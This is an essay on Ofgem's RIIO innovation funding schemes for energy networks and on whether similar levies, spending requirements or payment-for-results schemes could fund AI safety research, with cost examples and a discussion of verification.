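Most of these figures come from the National Audit Office, which put the NIA at about £20m a year for the electricity networks. That looks too low, because the Office gave the same companies' revenues as £8 billion, and 0.5% to 0.7% of that is £40m to £56m. The £20m would fit revenues of £3 billion to £4 billion, so it may cover only some of the companies, or it may be closer to what they spent. Since Ofgem set the limit as a percentage of revenue, £40m to £56m is the better estimate of what companies could charge their customers.

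NIC projects could involve a new way of operating the network or a new commercial arrangement, as well as new equipment. The Energy Networks Association collected ideas on a standard form that included these options. Proposers also stated on the form whether they accepted Ofgem's default terms on intellectual property, and their answer counted in the screening.

Those terms had to cover two kinds of intellectual property. Suppose a software firm brings its forecasting program to a trial and uses the project's money to write a new module for it. The program is "background" property, which the firm owned before the project, and the module is "foreground" property. Customers paid for the module, so there is a good case for letting every network use it. But the module may be useless without the program, and a small firm that has to give away its program will probably stay out of the project.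 Ofgem's *Electricity Network Innovation Competition Governance Document* (2017) therefore has separate licensing rules for each, as well as rules on ownership and royalties.

The same rules required companies to write a close-down report at the end of each project and take part in an annual conference. Their projects were also subject to audit. Ofgem's *Electricity Network Innovation Allowance Governance Document* required companies to register NIA projects, report on their progress and publish an annual summary. These rules made it easier to find out what a company had done, but they could not ensure that the trial had produced good evidence, which was the weakness Frame and colleagues had found in the LCNF.

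### A bigger stake for the companies

After the LCNF evaluation, Ofgem proposed to cut the electricity NIC from £90m to £70m a year. It saw little reason for a bigger budget because companies were not claiming all of the existing one, according to the trade press article *Innovation next steps* (Network, 2017). Ofgem also wanted companies to ask outsiders for ideas every year and respond to them publicly. Only network companies could bid, but Ofgem planned to explore with the government whether changing the law could open the contest to others.

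Ofgem also planned to abolish the reward for successful delivery, through which companies could recover their 10% contribution to a project. It argued that companies would propose better projects if their own money was at risk. The 2017 rules kept the reward only for projects that Ofgem had approved by 2016–17.

This would discourage bids for unneeded trials, but it could also discourage bids for useful ones. Suppose a £10m trial would save the company £0.5m and save wind farm owners £20m. If the company expects to recover its £1m contribution, it gains £0.5m by running the trial. If it can't recover the contribution, it would lose £0.5m, so it has no financial reason to bid. The company's willingness to contribute is therefore a good test of a project's value only when the company receives much of the benefit.

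### Restarting the grid from local generators

In one NIC project, National Grid's transmission business tested whether local sources such as solar panels, instead of large power stations, could restart the electricity system after a national blackout. Solving this problem would benefit almost everyone except the company's shareholders. The National Audit Office said the trial covered organisational, commercial and technical arrangements.

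Most power stations need electricity to start, because it drives their pumps, fans and control systems. In a conventional restart, a few large stations with their own emergency generators start first and energise the transmission lines around them. Other stations can then use power from those lines to start. Engineers reconnect customers in blocks, so that demand never exceeds what the running stations can supply.

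A restart from local sources works in the opposite direction. A generator on the distribution network energises the wires around it, supplies nearby customers, helps other small generators to start, and eventually sends power up to the transmission network. This is difficult because a small system is easily destabilised. If a 30MW generator is supplying 10MW and engineers reconnect a district that needs another 15MW, it has enough capacity but must more than double its output almost immediately. If it responds too slowly, the frequency of the supply falls and safety equipment may shut the generator down again. Solar farms are harder to use because they produce nothing at night and their equipment usually needs an existing supply to synchronise with.

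There are also commercial and organisational problems. Unlike a large power station, a small generator may have no staff on site to follow instructions in an emergency. Somebody has to pay its owner to be ready for an event that may never happen, and to install communications that work without mains power. The DNO's control room also has to manage part of a restart that transmission engineers would normally run.

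A project like this is a strong candidate for public or ring-fenced money, because the benefit of a faster restart is spread across the whole country. It is also very hard to evaluate. Suppose, for illustration, that the new method would shorten a national blackout by half a day, saving £2.5 billion. If such a blackout happens once in 100 years on average, the method is worth £25m a year. If it happens once in 500 years, the figure is £5m. Nobody has enough experience of national blackouts to say which estimate is closer.

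### What the RIIO-1 schemes achieved

By January 2020 Ofgem had evaluated some NIA schemes but had not commissioned a detailed independent evaluation of either the NIC or the NIA. The National Audit Office thought such an evaluation would help Ofgem design the funding for RIIO-2. The companies said the schemes had helped them build a culture of innovation. People in the industry generally welcomed the schemes, but many of those people had received the money.

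The Office saw signs that Ofgem could have directed the money better. Only five of 22 projects focused on reducing emissions from heat or transport, which it considered arguably the networks' two largest strategic issues. (Its own count of NIC awards was 25.) Counting projects is a crude test, because it ignores their size, and a trial that frees capacity on local wires can help people charge electric cars even if it isn't about transport. Still, one would expect this result when network companies choose the subjects, because replacing gas boilers with heat pumps is mainly a problem for households and the government until enough people do it to overload the local wires.

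In *Making Innovation Count*, Citizens Advice has since reviewed how transparently companies reported their NIA and SIF projects, but it did not estimate what the projects returned. Several organisations told Ofgem that its plans for better reporting in RIIO-3 matched the charity's findings. Ofgem's explanation of its RIIO-3 innovation decisions refers to lessons from RIIO-2 but does not estimate the savings from the NIC, the NIA or the SIF. The LCNF evaluation therefore remains the most detailed account of what customers received for this kind of spending, although it relies on the companies' forecasts.

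### Trying to recover the savings

The lack of good evidence became a problem when Ofgem tried to reclaim some of the benefits. Customers had paid for the research, and Ofgem argued that the companies' costs should now be falling because of it. In RIIO-2 it therefore added an "innovation uplift" of 0.2% a year to its efficiency targets.

According to the CMA's *RIIO-2 Energy Licence Modification Appeals* (2021), Ofgem assumed that even the most productive company could reduce its operating costs by 1.05% a year, and its investment and replacement costs by 0.95%. The uplift raised these targets to 1.25% and 1.15%. For a company with costs of £100m a year, the extra 0.2 percentage points a year reduce its allowance by £0.2m in the first year, £0.4m in the second and about £1m in the fifth, or about £3m out of £500m over the five years.

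Five of the companies or groups that appealed against RIIO-2 challenged the uplift: Cadent, Northern Gas Networks, SGN, Scottish Power's transmission business and Wales & West Utilities. GEMA said one of their main complaints was that the uplift counted the same savings twice.

Suppose a gas company used innovation money to develop a robot that repairs pipes from the inside, and the robot cut its annual costs from £100m to £99m. If the company put £99m in its business plan, customers would already get the saving through a lower allowance. Deducting another £1m would leave the company with £98m for work that costs £99m. But if the company left the robot out of its plan and asked for £100m, the same deduction would be fair. To set the right deduction, Ofgem needed to know how much of the saving the companies had already included in their own plans.

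The CMA also considered whether Ofgem had calculated the benefits correctly and whether it was right to treat the innovation funding as additional. Ofgem based its main efficiency target partly on productivity in other industries, where firms also do research, so the target already includes ordinary innovation. An extra deduction makes sense only if the networks' funding paid for something beyond that. The companies also argued that the uplift distorted their incentives. If a regulator claims the savings from innovation in advance, managers may see less reason to look for them.

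The CMA ruled against Ofgem in October 2021. It found errors in important parts of the evidence and concluded that Ofgem could not have supported an uplift of 0.2% without that evidence. The CMA accepted that some of the past funding had probably reduced costs. It considered whether a different figure would be more appropriate, but set the uplift at zero.

The CMA's order (2021) removed the uplift only for the five companies that had challenged it. National Grid's electricity and gas transmission businesses and Scottish Hydro Electric Transmission had appealed against other parts of RIIO-2, so the order did not change their efficiency targets.

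The ruling does not settle how much the innovation money saved. It does show that a regulator needs evidence for a specific amount if it wants to deduct a share of the savings from a company's allowance, because the company can appeal. The annual reports that Pöyry had recommended might have supplied some of that evidence. A rough estimate may be enough to justify continuing a fund, because the fund can be worthwhile across a wide range of possible returns.

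### How the Strategic Innovation Fund works

Ofgem introduced the SIF at the start of RIIO-2 with at least £450m, alongside at least £209m for the NIA, according to its *RIIO-2 Final Determinations*. Ofgem runs the SIF with Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency.

The biggest change is that Ofgem publishes "innovation challenges", and a project must address one. Ofgem's *Strategic Innovation Fund (SIF) Cycle 3 Innovation Challenges* (2025) includes faster network development, greater heat flexibility and green gas. Ofgem develops the challenges with network companies, other innovators, government and academics. It looks for problems that matter to national climate targets, that networks can help to solve, and that other public programmes do not already cover.

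The money comes in three phases, and a company must apply again for each:

- *Discovery* tests whether an idea is feasible.
- *Alpha* develops it experimentally, for up to eight months and £500,000.
- *Beta* demonstrates it on a working network for up to five years. Awards are above £500,000, and a company that wants more than £10m must justify this before it applies.

Innovate UK first checks that an application fits the challenge. Independent experts then score it against eight criteria. The project must address the challenge, offer customers a potential net benefit, involve network innovation, avoid harming competitive markets, be novel or risky, include a range of partners, give value for money and have a sound method. For the alpha phase, at least two of the three experts must recommend the project. They recommend either full funding or none, and may suggest conditions. Ofgem makes the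 final decision.

National Grid's project on "live line working" shows the purpose of the phases. Engineers normally switch off a power line before they repair it, which can force the system operator to pay generators to reduce their output. In the discovery phase, the company reviewed how much it needed these outages. In 2025 Ofgem awarded it £458,121 towards the £509,025 cost of an alpha phase to compare designs, tools and procedures for working on lines that are still carrying power. The plan includes a demonstration on a dead circuit. The company would try the method on a live circuit only in a beta phase, after dealing with the more obvious dangers.

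The phases also limit how much Ofgem loses on bad ideas. The table shows the cycle four awards from Ofgem's *February 2026 SIF Funding Direction* (2026).

| Phase | Projects | Total | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Discovery | 13 | £1.8m | £0.14m |
| Alpha | 7 | £3.3m | £0.47m |
| Beta | 5 | £31.6m | £6.33m |
| All | 25 | £36.7m | £1.47m |

At these average costs, taking ten ideas straight to a full demonstration would cost about £63m. If Ofgem instead funded ten discovery projects, continued with the best five and demonstrated the best three, it would spend about £23m. The saving depends on whether a cheap early study can identify the bad ideas. If it can't, Ofgem will reject some good ones and still pay to demonstrate some poor ones. (The projects in the table are not a single group at different stages. The seven alpha projects, for example, did not come from the 13 discovery projects.)

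The awards also suggest that companies design projects to fit the limits. Two of the seven alpha projects received within £500 of the £500,000 maximum, and five of the 13 discovery awards fell between £148,000 and £150,000. The largest beta award, £9.94m for Pathways to 2050, was just below the level that requires advance justification. Some projects may need exactly that much, but it would be surprising if so many did. The experts recommend either all of the money or none of it, so a company has little reason to ask for less.

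Setting challenges has not guaranteed applications. In cycle three, companies submitted five alpha projects, but none were for the challenge on greater heat flexibility or any of the seven newest challenges. Ofgem expects gaps like this because companies can apply several times a year. One company also submitted a beta project under an earlier challenge on electric heating. But the fund still depends on a network company wanting to do the work, which also limited the NIC.

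Customers across the country pay for the SIF, whichever company runs a project, because other companies are supposed to benefit from the results. The national electricity system operator and National Gas collect the money through transmission charges and pass it to the companies in instalments. Beta projects from cycle four will receive payments until 2030. Every year, companies return any money they haven't spent, any they spent in ways Ofgem disallows, and any royalties due to customers. A company therefore can't profit from underspending its SIF money the way it could with an ordinary totex allowance.

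### Innovation money in RIIO-3

In 2010 Ofgem expected that RIIO's ordinary incentives would eventually make a separate innovation fund unnecessary. Fifteen years later it decided to provide about £760m of innovation funding for RIIO-3, with £258.5m through the NIA and about £500m through the SIF.

The table gives the NIA figures, grouped from Ofgem's amounts for individual companies.

| | Requested | Draft decision | Final decision |
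|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three electricity transmission companies | £183.0m | £158.2m | £164.0m |
| Five gas companies | £145.6m | £57.3m | £94.6m |

National Grid's electricity transmission business receives £117.5m, nearly half of the total. Every network company objected to its draft allowance, and Ofgem raised most of them after receiving more evidence. SGN's rose from £6.2m to £24.3m. An increase that large suggests that either SGN's first submission was poor or Ofgem had been too strict. Companies that don't spend their NIA money on eligible projects lose it.

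Ofgem will also supervise the NIA more closely and challenge companies that report badly. Almost all of the 23 organisations that responded warned Ofgem not to slow projects down with paperwork.

The SIF's £500m includes £50m for a new deployment fund, leaving £450m for research and trials, the same as the minimum in RIIO-2. The deployment fund will help companies introduce proven innovations, including ones developed without Ofgem's money. The case for subsidising research also applies to deployment, as does the risk of paying for changes that companies would have made anyway. The eligibility rules will be important, but Ofgem had not yet settled them when it announced the decision.

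Several other changes respond to problems with the earlier schemes:

- Ofgem will set long-term challenges and targets, and check progress against them every year.
- The 10% contribution remains the default, but Ofgem can waive it for very risky projects, or where the benefits go to consumers or others outside the networks. It can ask for more if a project is less risky.
- Outsiders can propose projects directly to Ofgem in areas where consumers would benefit but networks probably would not.
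- Companies must report more fully on what happens to SIF projects after the trial.

In the £10m trial described earlier, the company gained £0.5m and wind farm owners gained £20m. The flexible contribution would help, because without the £1m charge the company would have a reason to run the trial. The route for outsiders is weaker. Ofgem will discuss their proposals with the network companies, but no company has to take one on, so a small firm still has to find a network willing to test its idea.

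Ofgem had intended to abolish the discovery phase, partly because of complaints about bureaucracy, but kept it after simplifying the application process. It dropped a plan to fund an advice service for innovators because a new provider would have added another place they had to go for help, and supporting an existing one seemed unfair to companies that did not already use it.

Eight organisations, half of them network companies, asked for reports on the difficulties after a trial as well as the successes, and Ofgem agreed. These reports could begin to fill the gap in evidence that weakened Ofgem's case before the CMA, if companies include their actual savings in a form that others can check.

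### The dispute over hydrogen

The most contested decision limits the use of the NIA for gas projects. From April 2026, companies can't use it for work on hydrogen heating, blending hydrogen into the gas supply, or capturing and storing carbon dioxide. They can still use it for biomethane, a gas made from organic waste, and for decommissioning parts of the network.

Ofgem's reason is that the future of the gas network is too uncertain, and that customers already paid for substantial research on it in RIIO-2. Five organisations outside the network companies supported the decision. Eight respondents opposed it, arguing that it would delay the evidence needed for climate policy and that the alternative sources of money don't suit early research. National Gas added that reusing its pipelines for other gases could spare customers the cost of abandoning them.

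Xoserve (2025), which runs central data services for the gas industry, similarly complained that the restrictions would delay progress towards a net zero gas system. It described the wider settlement as "spending £28 billion to stand still". Xoserve has an interest in the outcome, since hydrogen blending would require changes to the systems it runs. But it also called Ofgem's caution understandable, given the lack of a clear government policy, and welcomed the continued support for biomethane.

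Another route to funding is Ofgem's re-opener for small decarbonisation projects, but Xoserve says it will be available for blending only after the HSE completes its safety assessment and the government issues an instruction. Ofgem has said it will reconsider its position on hydrogen heating and blending if government decisions make more research necessary.

Whether waiting is sensible depends largely on how likely the government is to choose hydrogen. Suppose £20m of research now would save £150m if the country later used hydrogen for heating, and nothing otherwise. If the chance of that is 10%, the research has an expected benefit of £15m and is not worth its cost. If the chance is 20%, the expected benefit is £30m and the research is worth funding. The gas companies can reasonably say that the probability isn't fixed, because without the research the government may reject hydrogen for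 lack of evidence. That is a good reason for somebody to fund the work, but a weaker reason to charge it to gas customers, many of whom may have switched to electric heating before any hydrogen arrives.

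## Could a RIIO-style scheme pay for AI safety work?

RIIO pays for research and safety work through the revenue that Ofgem allows each company to collect. This works because network companies have captive customers, need a licence, and own equipment that customers pay off over decades. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, set their own prices and compete for customers. They have no allowed revenue that a government could increase to fund AI safety, which is work to keep AI systems under human control and prevent their misuse. A government could still raise the money in other ways and borrow some of RIIO's rules for spending it.

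### What AI lacks

If Ofgem lets a network company spend an extra £10m on research, the company adds the cost to its charges and its shareholders lose nothing. If a government ordered a single AI developer to spend an extra $10m, the developer would have to raise its prices and risk losing customers, cut other spending, or accept a lower profit.

AI developers do risk losing customers. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* reports that Meta, one of Anthropic's largest customers, has been looking to reduce its use of Anthropic's Claude models. The article also cites a survey in which 59% of executives at large companies planned to make more use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

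| | British energy network | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Can't choose another network | Can switch to a rival or an open-weight model |
| Prices | Ofgem limits them in advance | The company sets its own |
| Permission to operate | A licence that Ofgem can modify or revoke | No comparable licence in Britain or the United States |
| Main investment | Pipes and cables that customers may pay off over 45 years | Computing power, partly under contracts of three to ten years |
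| Similar companies for comparison | 14 DNOs in electricity distribution | About five |

A government could create a licence. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recalls that OpenAI supported licensing for powerful models in 2023, but the US federal government has since opposed states' attempts to regulate them. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants national regulators with the power to license frontier developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that a law should cover large developers as companies, rather than their individual models or uses. Ofgem similarly licenses the company that runs a network rather than each cable.

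Price control would be much harder to justify. A regulator would have to estimate the efficient cost of training a model that nobody has trained before. Competition already limits what developers can charge, which removes Ofgem's main reason for setting prices.

The long life of a network also gives Ofgem time to correct its mistakes. It was still settling parts of RIIO-1 more than a year after the price controls ended, because it knew the same companies would still be serving the same customers. A regulator could not assume this about an AI developer. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic's revenue grew from $41m in 2023 to $33bn in the first nine months of 2026, and a company that grows so quickly might also shrink or merge. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that its computing contracts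 include one with SpaceXAI that runs into 2029 and another with Amazon that runs to April 2036. A regulator that wanted unspent safety money back would need to recover it within a year or two.

### Regulatory markets

The proposal closest to RIIO's idea of paying for outputs is the regulatory market. As Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe it, a government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve them. Every developer must hire one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, but the government sets the standard of protection and can suspend the licence of a regulator that fails to meet it. (Gillian Hadfield is an academic. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI when they first published the idea and now works at Anthropic, so he has an interest in how governments regulate developers.)

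One of their examples is the risk that someone will use a frontier model to make a biological weapon. Developers already look for such dangers by trying to make their own models misbehave, which is called red-teaming, and hire outside groups to help. Each developer currently decides what result is good enough. In a regulatory market, the government would set that standard, and the private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of testing.

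The funding works differently from RIIO's. Developers pay fees for regulation, and private regulators invest in research hoping to win more clients. Nobody sets money aside for research that would help every developer but no regulator could sell.

Another danger is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) discuss credit rating agencies in the 2008 financial crisis and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as examples of the limits of mixing public and private regulation. They find more hopeful lessons in the private certification of medical devices and the regulation of legal services in Britain.

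Hadfield and Clark propose keeping enough regulators in the market that a government can credibly threaten to revoke one's licence. This may be difficult with so few clients, since the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers. If three regulators shared five developers, at least one would have no more than one client and would risk losing all its income by being strict.

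*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) also relies on private bodies that the government authorises and oversees, but certification would be voluntary. In return, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. The government would spend little, though some victims might lose the chance of compensation from the developer.

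None of these proposals sets a developer's revenue or includes a ring-fenced research budget like RIIO's. The three funding designs below apply RIIO's rules to AI by analogy.

### How much a network-style percentage would raise

The table applies the NIA's rate of 0.5% to 0.7% of revenue to Anthropic and OpenAI, which earn most of their money from AI.

| Measure of annual revenue | 0.5% | 0.7% |
|---|---:|---:|
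| Anthropic's run rate in May 2026 (over $47bn) | $235m | $330m |
| Anthropic's run rate on 31 October 2026 ($81bn) | $405m | $567m |
| Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four ($68bn) | $339m | $475m |
| OpenAI's run rate in October 2026 (nearly $50bn) | $250m | $350m |

A run rate is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year. Run rates are unaudited, and reports of them can differ widely. The OpenAI figure comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. A month earlier, Axios had put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70bn. The difference would change OpenAI's contribution by $100m to $140m a year, so a real scheme would have to use audited revenue.

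Even the lowest figure is large compared with existing public funds. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project supports research on making AI systems do what people intend. It has £27m in total, or about $35m at $1.30 to the pound, according to the Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. At its October run rate, Anthropic alone would contribute 11 to 16 times as much every year. The Institute has also awarded 20 grants of up to £200,000 for protecting infrastructure and other systems that society depends on, according to its *Strengthening AI Resilience*. Charities fund research too, and Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* covers topics such as sophisticated misbehaviour by language models. These comparisons leave out the developers' own safety teams, which may already cost more than 0.7% of revenue.

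A fund this big might struggle to find enough good projects. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications and made 60 grants, averaging about £450,000. Funding every application at that average would have cost about £360m ($470m), which is within the range of Anthropic's contribution for a single year. The DNOs took up only about half of the Low Carbon Networks Fund, and Frame and colleagues thought it should have started small and grown. An AI fund could start that way. A charge of 0.05% on Anthropic would raise $40m a year, slightly more than the whole Alignment Project.

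Deciding what counts as revenue is harder for an AI company than for an energy network. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising and can build AI into products they give away. A charge on all their revenue would fall mainly on their advertising income, but they could reduce a charge on AI revenue alone by recording more of their income elsewhere. Revenue is also a poor guide to danger, since a company could use a risky model internally for months without selling access to it.

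### Three ways to pay

| | Spending requirement | Levy and open contest | Payment for results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest part of RIIO | NIA | SIF | Output rewards and price control deliverables |
| Who pays | Each developer, and its customers if it can raise prices | All large developers, in proportion to revenue | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy |
| Who chooses | The developer chooses the projects | An independent panel chooses the projects | The government chooses the result and suppliers choose the method |
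| Who owns the results | The developer, unless the rules make it share them | The researchers, who must publish | The supplier, unless the government buys the rights |
| How the money could replace existing spending | Developers relabel current work | Developers cut their own safety budgets | The government pays for results that developers would have produced anyway |

The last row concerns additionality, which was also the weakest part of the evidence on the Low Carbon Networks Fund.

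### Requiring developers to spend a share of revenue

Suppose a developer with revenue of $80bn must spend 0.7% of it, or $560m, on safety. If it already spends $600m on work that meets the definition, the rule changes nothing. If it spends $400m, it may be able to fill the gap by relabelling $160m of ordinary cybersecurity spending as safety. The government could instead require developers to spend more on safety than they did the previous year, but that would be hardest on the developer that had already spent the most and would give the others a reason to spend little before the rule began.

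Developers could also exaggerate the cost of the computing power that safety researchers need. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a US advocacy group, quotes a researcher's resignation post complaining that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. A developer that uses its own computers decides what to charge its safety team for them. If it charges $500m for computing that cost $200m, it can meet most of the requirement with far less research. The rule would have to value computing at cost or require developers to give safety teams a share of the computing power itself.

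Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a voluntary 25% tax credit for developers' research on security and responsible development. To qualify, a developer would have to maintain a public policy on how it will manage risks as its models become more capable, and its research would have to fall within eight areas.

A credit like this can be expensive for the amount of research it adds. If a developer already spends $400m and the credit leads it to spend $450m, taxpayers give up $112.5m to get $50m of extra research. If the credit covered only spending above the original $400m, it would cost $12.5m and give the developer the same reward for each extra dollar. But the government would have to know the original figure and prevent developers from manipulating it. A credit may also be worth little to a company without a tax bill, and Anthropic has reported a net loss every year since its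 founding.

*Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Eyal and Arbel, 2025) proposes rewards for safety research, tax credits for consumers who buy safe AI, and escalating tax penalties for developers that don't comply, with the proceeds redistributed. Penalties could pay for part of the scheme, but they would raise less money as compliance improved.

Whether the requirement is compulsory or voluntary, the developer chooses the projects and will probably favour those that help its own products. Ofgem's licensing rules for innovation projects could help spread the results. A developer might keep its model to itself, since it existed before the project, but let rivals use a monitoring tool it built with the required spending. The tool would be less useful to rivals if it worked only with that model.

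### A levy and an open contest

A levy would take the choice of projects away from AI developers. They would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would publish a list of problems, invite applications and require the winners to publish their results. Outsiders could apply directly, unlike in Ofgem's Network Innovation Competition, where only network companies were allowed to bid.

The Alignment Project already chooses projects in much this way. Its staff assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the team's ability. They shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined the full proposals.

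The Project's money is voluntary, and some of it comes from the companies whose systems the research concerns. OpenAI contributed £5.6m, about a fifth of the total and roughly 0.015% of its reported run rate. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also partners. The AI Safety Fund's *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024) promises applicants that criticism of the fund's donors will not count against them. A compulsory levy would make such promises more reliable, because a developer could not withdraw its money after an embarrassing result.

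Proposals for AI taxes often give the money to other causes:

- The head of the French developer Mistral suggested a levy of 1% to 1.5% of revenue from AI models sold in Europe, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Mistral's CEO Proposes a European Revenue Levy on AI to Compensate Creators*. This is about twice the NIA's percentage, but the money would go to cultural industries, and AI companies would get more legal certainty about copyright.
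- Fortune (2026) describes plans by US senators to tax data centres or AI companies and use some of the money for workers. Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in the companies.
- The Asset's *Taxing AI to serve public good* lists safety research as one possible use of an earmarked tax, along with electricity grids, worker training and mental health.
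- *Data Taxation* proposes a tax on the data that developers use for training, with some of the money for safety research. Its main purpose is to slow progress towards human-level AI, and the better it did that, the less it would raise.

Safety research would therefore have to compete with displaced workers, musicians and power lines for the same money.

A developer that paid $500m into the fund might cut its own safety budget by $300m, so the levy would add only $200m to safety spending. The DNOs' other research spending stayed about the same when the Low Carbon Networks Fund began, but they had been spending very little, and AI developers have more to cut. The work would also move to people who may not have enough computing power or access to unreleased models.

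The Alignment Project offers researchers up to £1m. Anthropic earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS, which implies computing costs of about $10bn. At that rate, £1m would have paid for about 17 minutes of Anthropic's computing. Many useful studies need far less computing than training a model does, but some require experiments on the largest models. The UK government invited partners to contribute computing power to the Project as well as money. A levy could go further and require developers to provide computing power and access to their models. Otherwise, researchers would depend on the developers' goodwill, much as small firms with ideas for the networks depend on the network companies.

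### Paying for results

A government could also promise to pay only when someone produces a specified result. *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* defines these commitments as promises to buy or subsidise something if somebody can invent and produce it. A reader commented under the article that a group is considering one for "AI Safety" credits, but did not explain how the credits would work.

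Suppose a government wants a tool that detects a particular kind of deception in AI models. A team would need $15m to develop it and thinks it has a 20% chance of success. If the government promises $100m for a working tool, the team's expected payment is $20m and the attempt is worthwhile, but at $50m the expected payment is only $10m and the team won't try. A grant would be cheaper on average, at $15m an attempt instead of $20m, but taxpayers would pay even if the project failed. Paying only for success also discourages teams that privately doubt their own ideas.

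To set the payment, the government has to estimate what the work will cost and how likely it is to succeed, and the suppliers know more about both than it does. Small university teams may be unable to finance $15m of work in advance, so the rich developers could win most of the money. One remedy would be to give several teams small grants first, as the SIF does, and save the large payment for a finished result.

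A developer might already have the tool and collect $100m for it the next day. The power-cut incentive had a similar fault, because it rewarded DNOs for beating targets they had already reached. A government could require suppliers to license the result to every developer, so the public would at least gain something from a tool that one company had kept to itself. All of this depends on measuring whether the work succeeded, which is much harder for AI safety than for power cuts.

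### Shared knowledge and competitive pressure

The economic case for shared funding is similar to that for the Low Carbon Networks Fund. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* says that leading developers do most of the safety research on the largest models, but often have weaker commercial reasons to fund basic safety science than to improve their products. If a $100m project would produce a method worth $30m to each of five developers, none will pay for it alone, although together they would gain $150m from it. With a levy of $20m each, every developer gains $10m. A voluntary agreement might achieve the same, but any developer that stayed out would still get the $30m benefit without paying.

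A levy could also ease competitive pressure, because if every developer pays the same percentage, none falls behind by paying for research. Clark and Hadfield argue that making AI safe is costly and slow, so a company that takes the time may fall behind its rivals. Anthropic's prospectus for its 2026 share sale suggests that this pressure affects even a company that emphasises safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

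But the levy is small compared with what a developer gains by releasing models quickly. At 0.7% of annual revenue, it costs a developer about two and a half days of sales. If holding back a model for a month would cost several weeks' sales, the levy barely reduces the pressure to release. Even if it funds research on when a model is safe to release, it cannot make a developer wait for the results.

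The levy would also have to reach foreign rivals. As in the Mistral proposal, a government could charge it on sales in its own country, wherever the developer is based. Open-weight models would be harder to include because their developers may earn little from their users.

### Capture, missing information and speed

Large developers might gain control of a scheme they paid for. In a column summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), Michael Hiltzik argues that the regulation big AI firms propose amounts to self-regulation. Many experts qualified to judge safety research work for these firms, or may want to later. If the firms gained control, they could win back much of their levy in grants and impose paperwork that smaller rivals could not afford. A fund could limit this by exempting small developers, publishing reviewers' interests and barring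 companies that pay the levy from receiving grants.

The fund's dependence on the industry's growth would be harder to remove. If a government restricted the sale of dangerous models and Anthropic's revenue fell by a third, a 0.7% levy on the company would raise about $190m less a year. Researchers who relied on the money would have a reason to oppose the restriction, even if their own work supported it.

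The government would also know less about costs than Ofgem does. Ofgem had 14 DNOs doing similar work and decades of cost data, and it still set some allowances far too high. An AI regulator would have about five developers to compare and no reliable unit costs for research. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a related weakness in a US plan for compulsory testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal agency. Developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the strength of the requirement would depend on the agency's staff and tools.

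A levy could pay for more staff. A contest needs less information than a RIIO allowance because the panel can compare proposals without estimating a developer's total costs, though the panel would still need people who understand the research. The contest is therefore the most practical of the three designs. The spending requirement is the easiest to evade because it relies most on the developers' own accounts.

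RIIO's long terms would suit AI badly if they fixed payments in cash. If a government had set a five-year cash payment in 2023 at 0.7% of Anthropic's revenue, the company would now be paying $287,000 a year. The same percentage of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 is about $230m. The research topics could become outdated just as quickly. Even the SIF's alpha phase can last eight months, and Anthropic's run rate rose by about 70% in roughly five months.

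A scheme could instead fix the percentage and the rules for several years, and choose new problems every few months. Some research should also stay useful for longer than a test designed for one model. The Alignment Project funds work in mathematics and learning theory, and Schmidt Sciences seeks approaches that will not quickly become obsolete. These projects need steady funding for years, so the fund would have to save some of its income while revenues were rising, in case they later fell.

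## Could anyone verify AI safety outputs?

If a fund pays for AI safety results, someone has to check that it got them. AI safety is more like National Grid's ageing equipment than like power cuts, which Ofgem could count, because the worst failures are rare and the company holds most of the information. Some useful outputs are still fairly easy to check, and a scheme could start with those.

### What a fund could pay for

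| Type of output | Example | Suitable payment |
|---|---|---|
| Work done | An outside team completes a test, or the developer installs a monitoring system | Funding that the developer must return if it doesn't deliver |
| Measured performance | A model deceives users less often in tests it hasn't seen before | A capped reward |
| The outcome wanted | No model causes serious harm | Neither |

A fund could treat work done like a price control deliverable. Adding a reward would encourage developers to do more of whatever is cheapest. If an evaluation costs $200,000 and the fund pays $300,000 for each one, a developer gains most by commissioning many undemanding evaluations.

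Work done is the easiest type of output to verify because it leaves records. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a rule at OpenAI that would leave such records. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false positive, the company halts the process that caused it. An auditor could check the times of alerts and halts much as Ofgem's auditors check when a power cut began.

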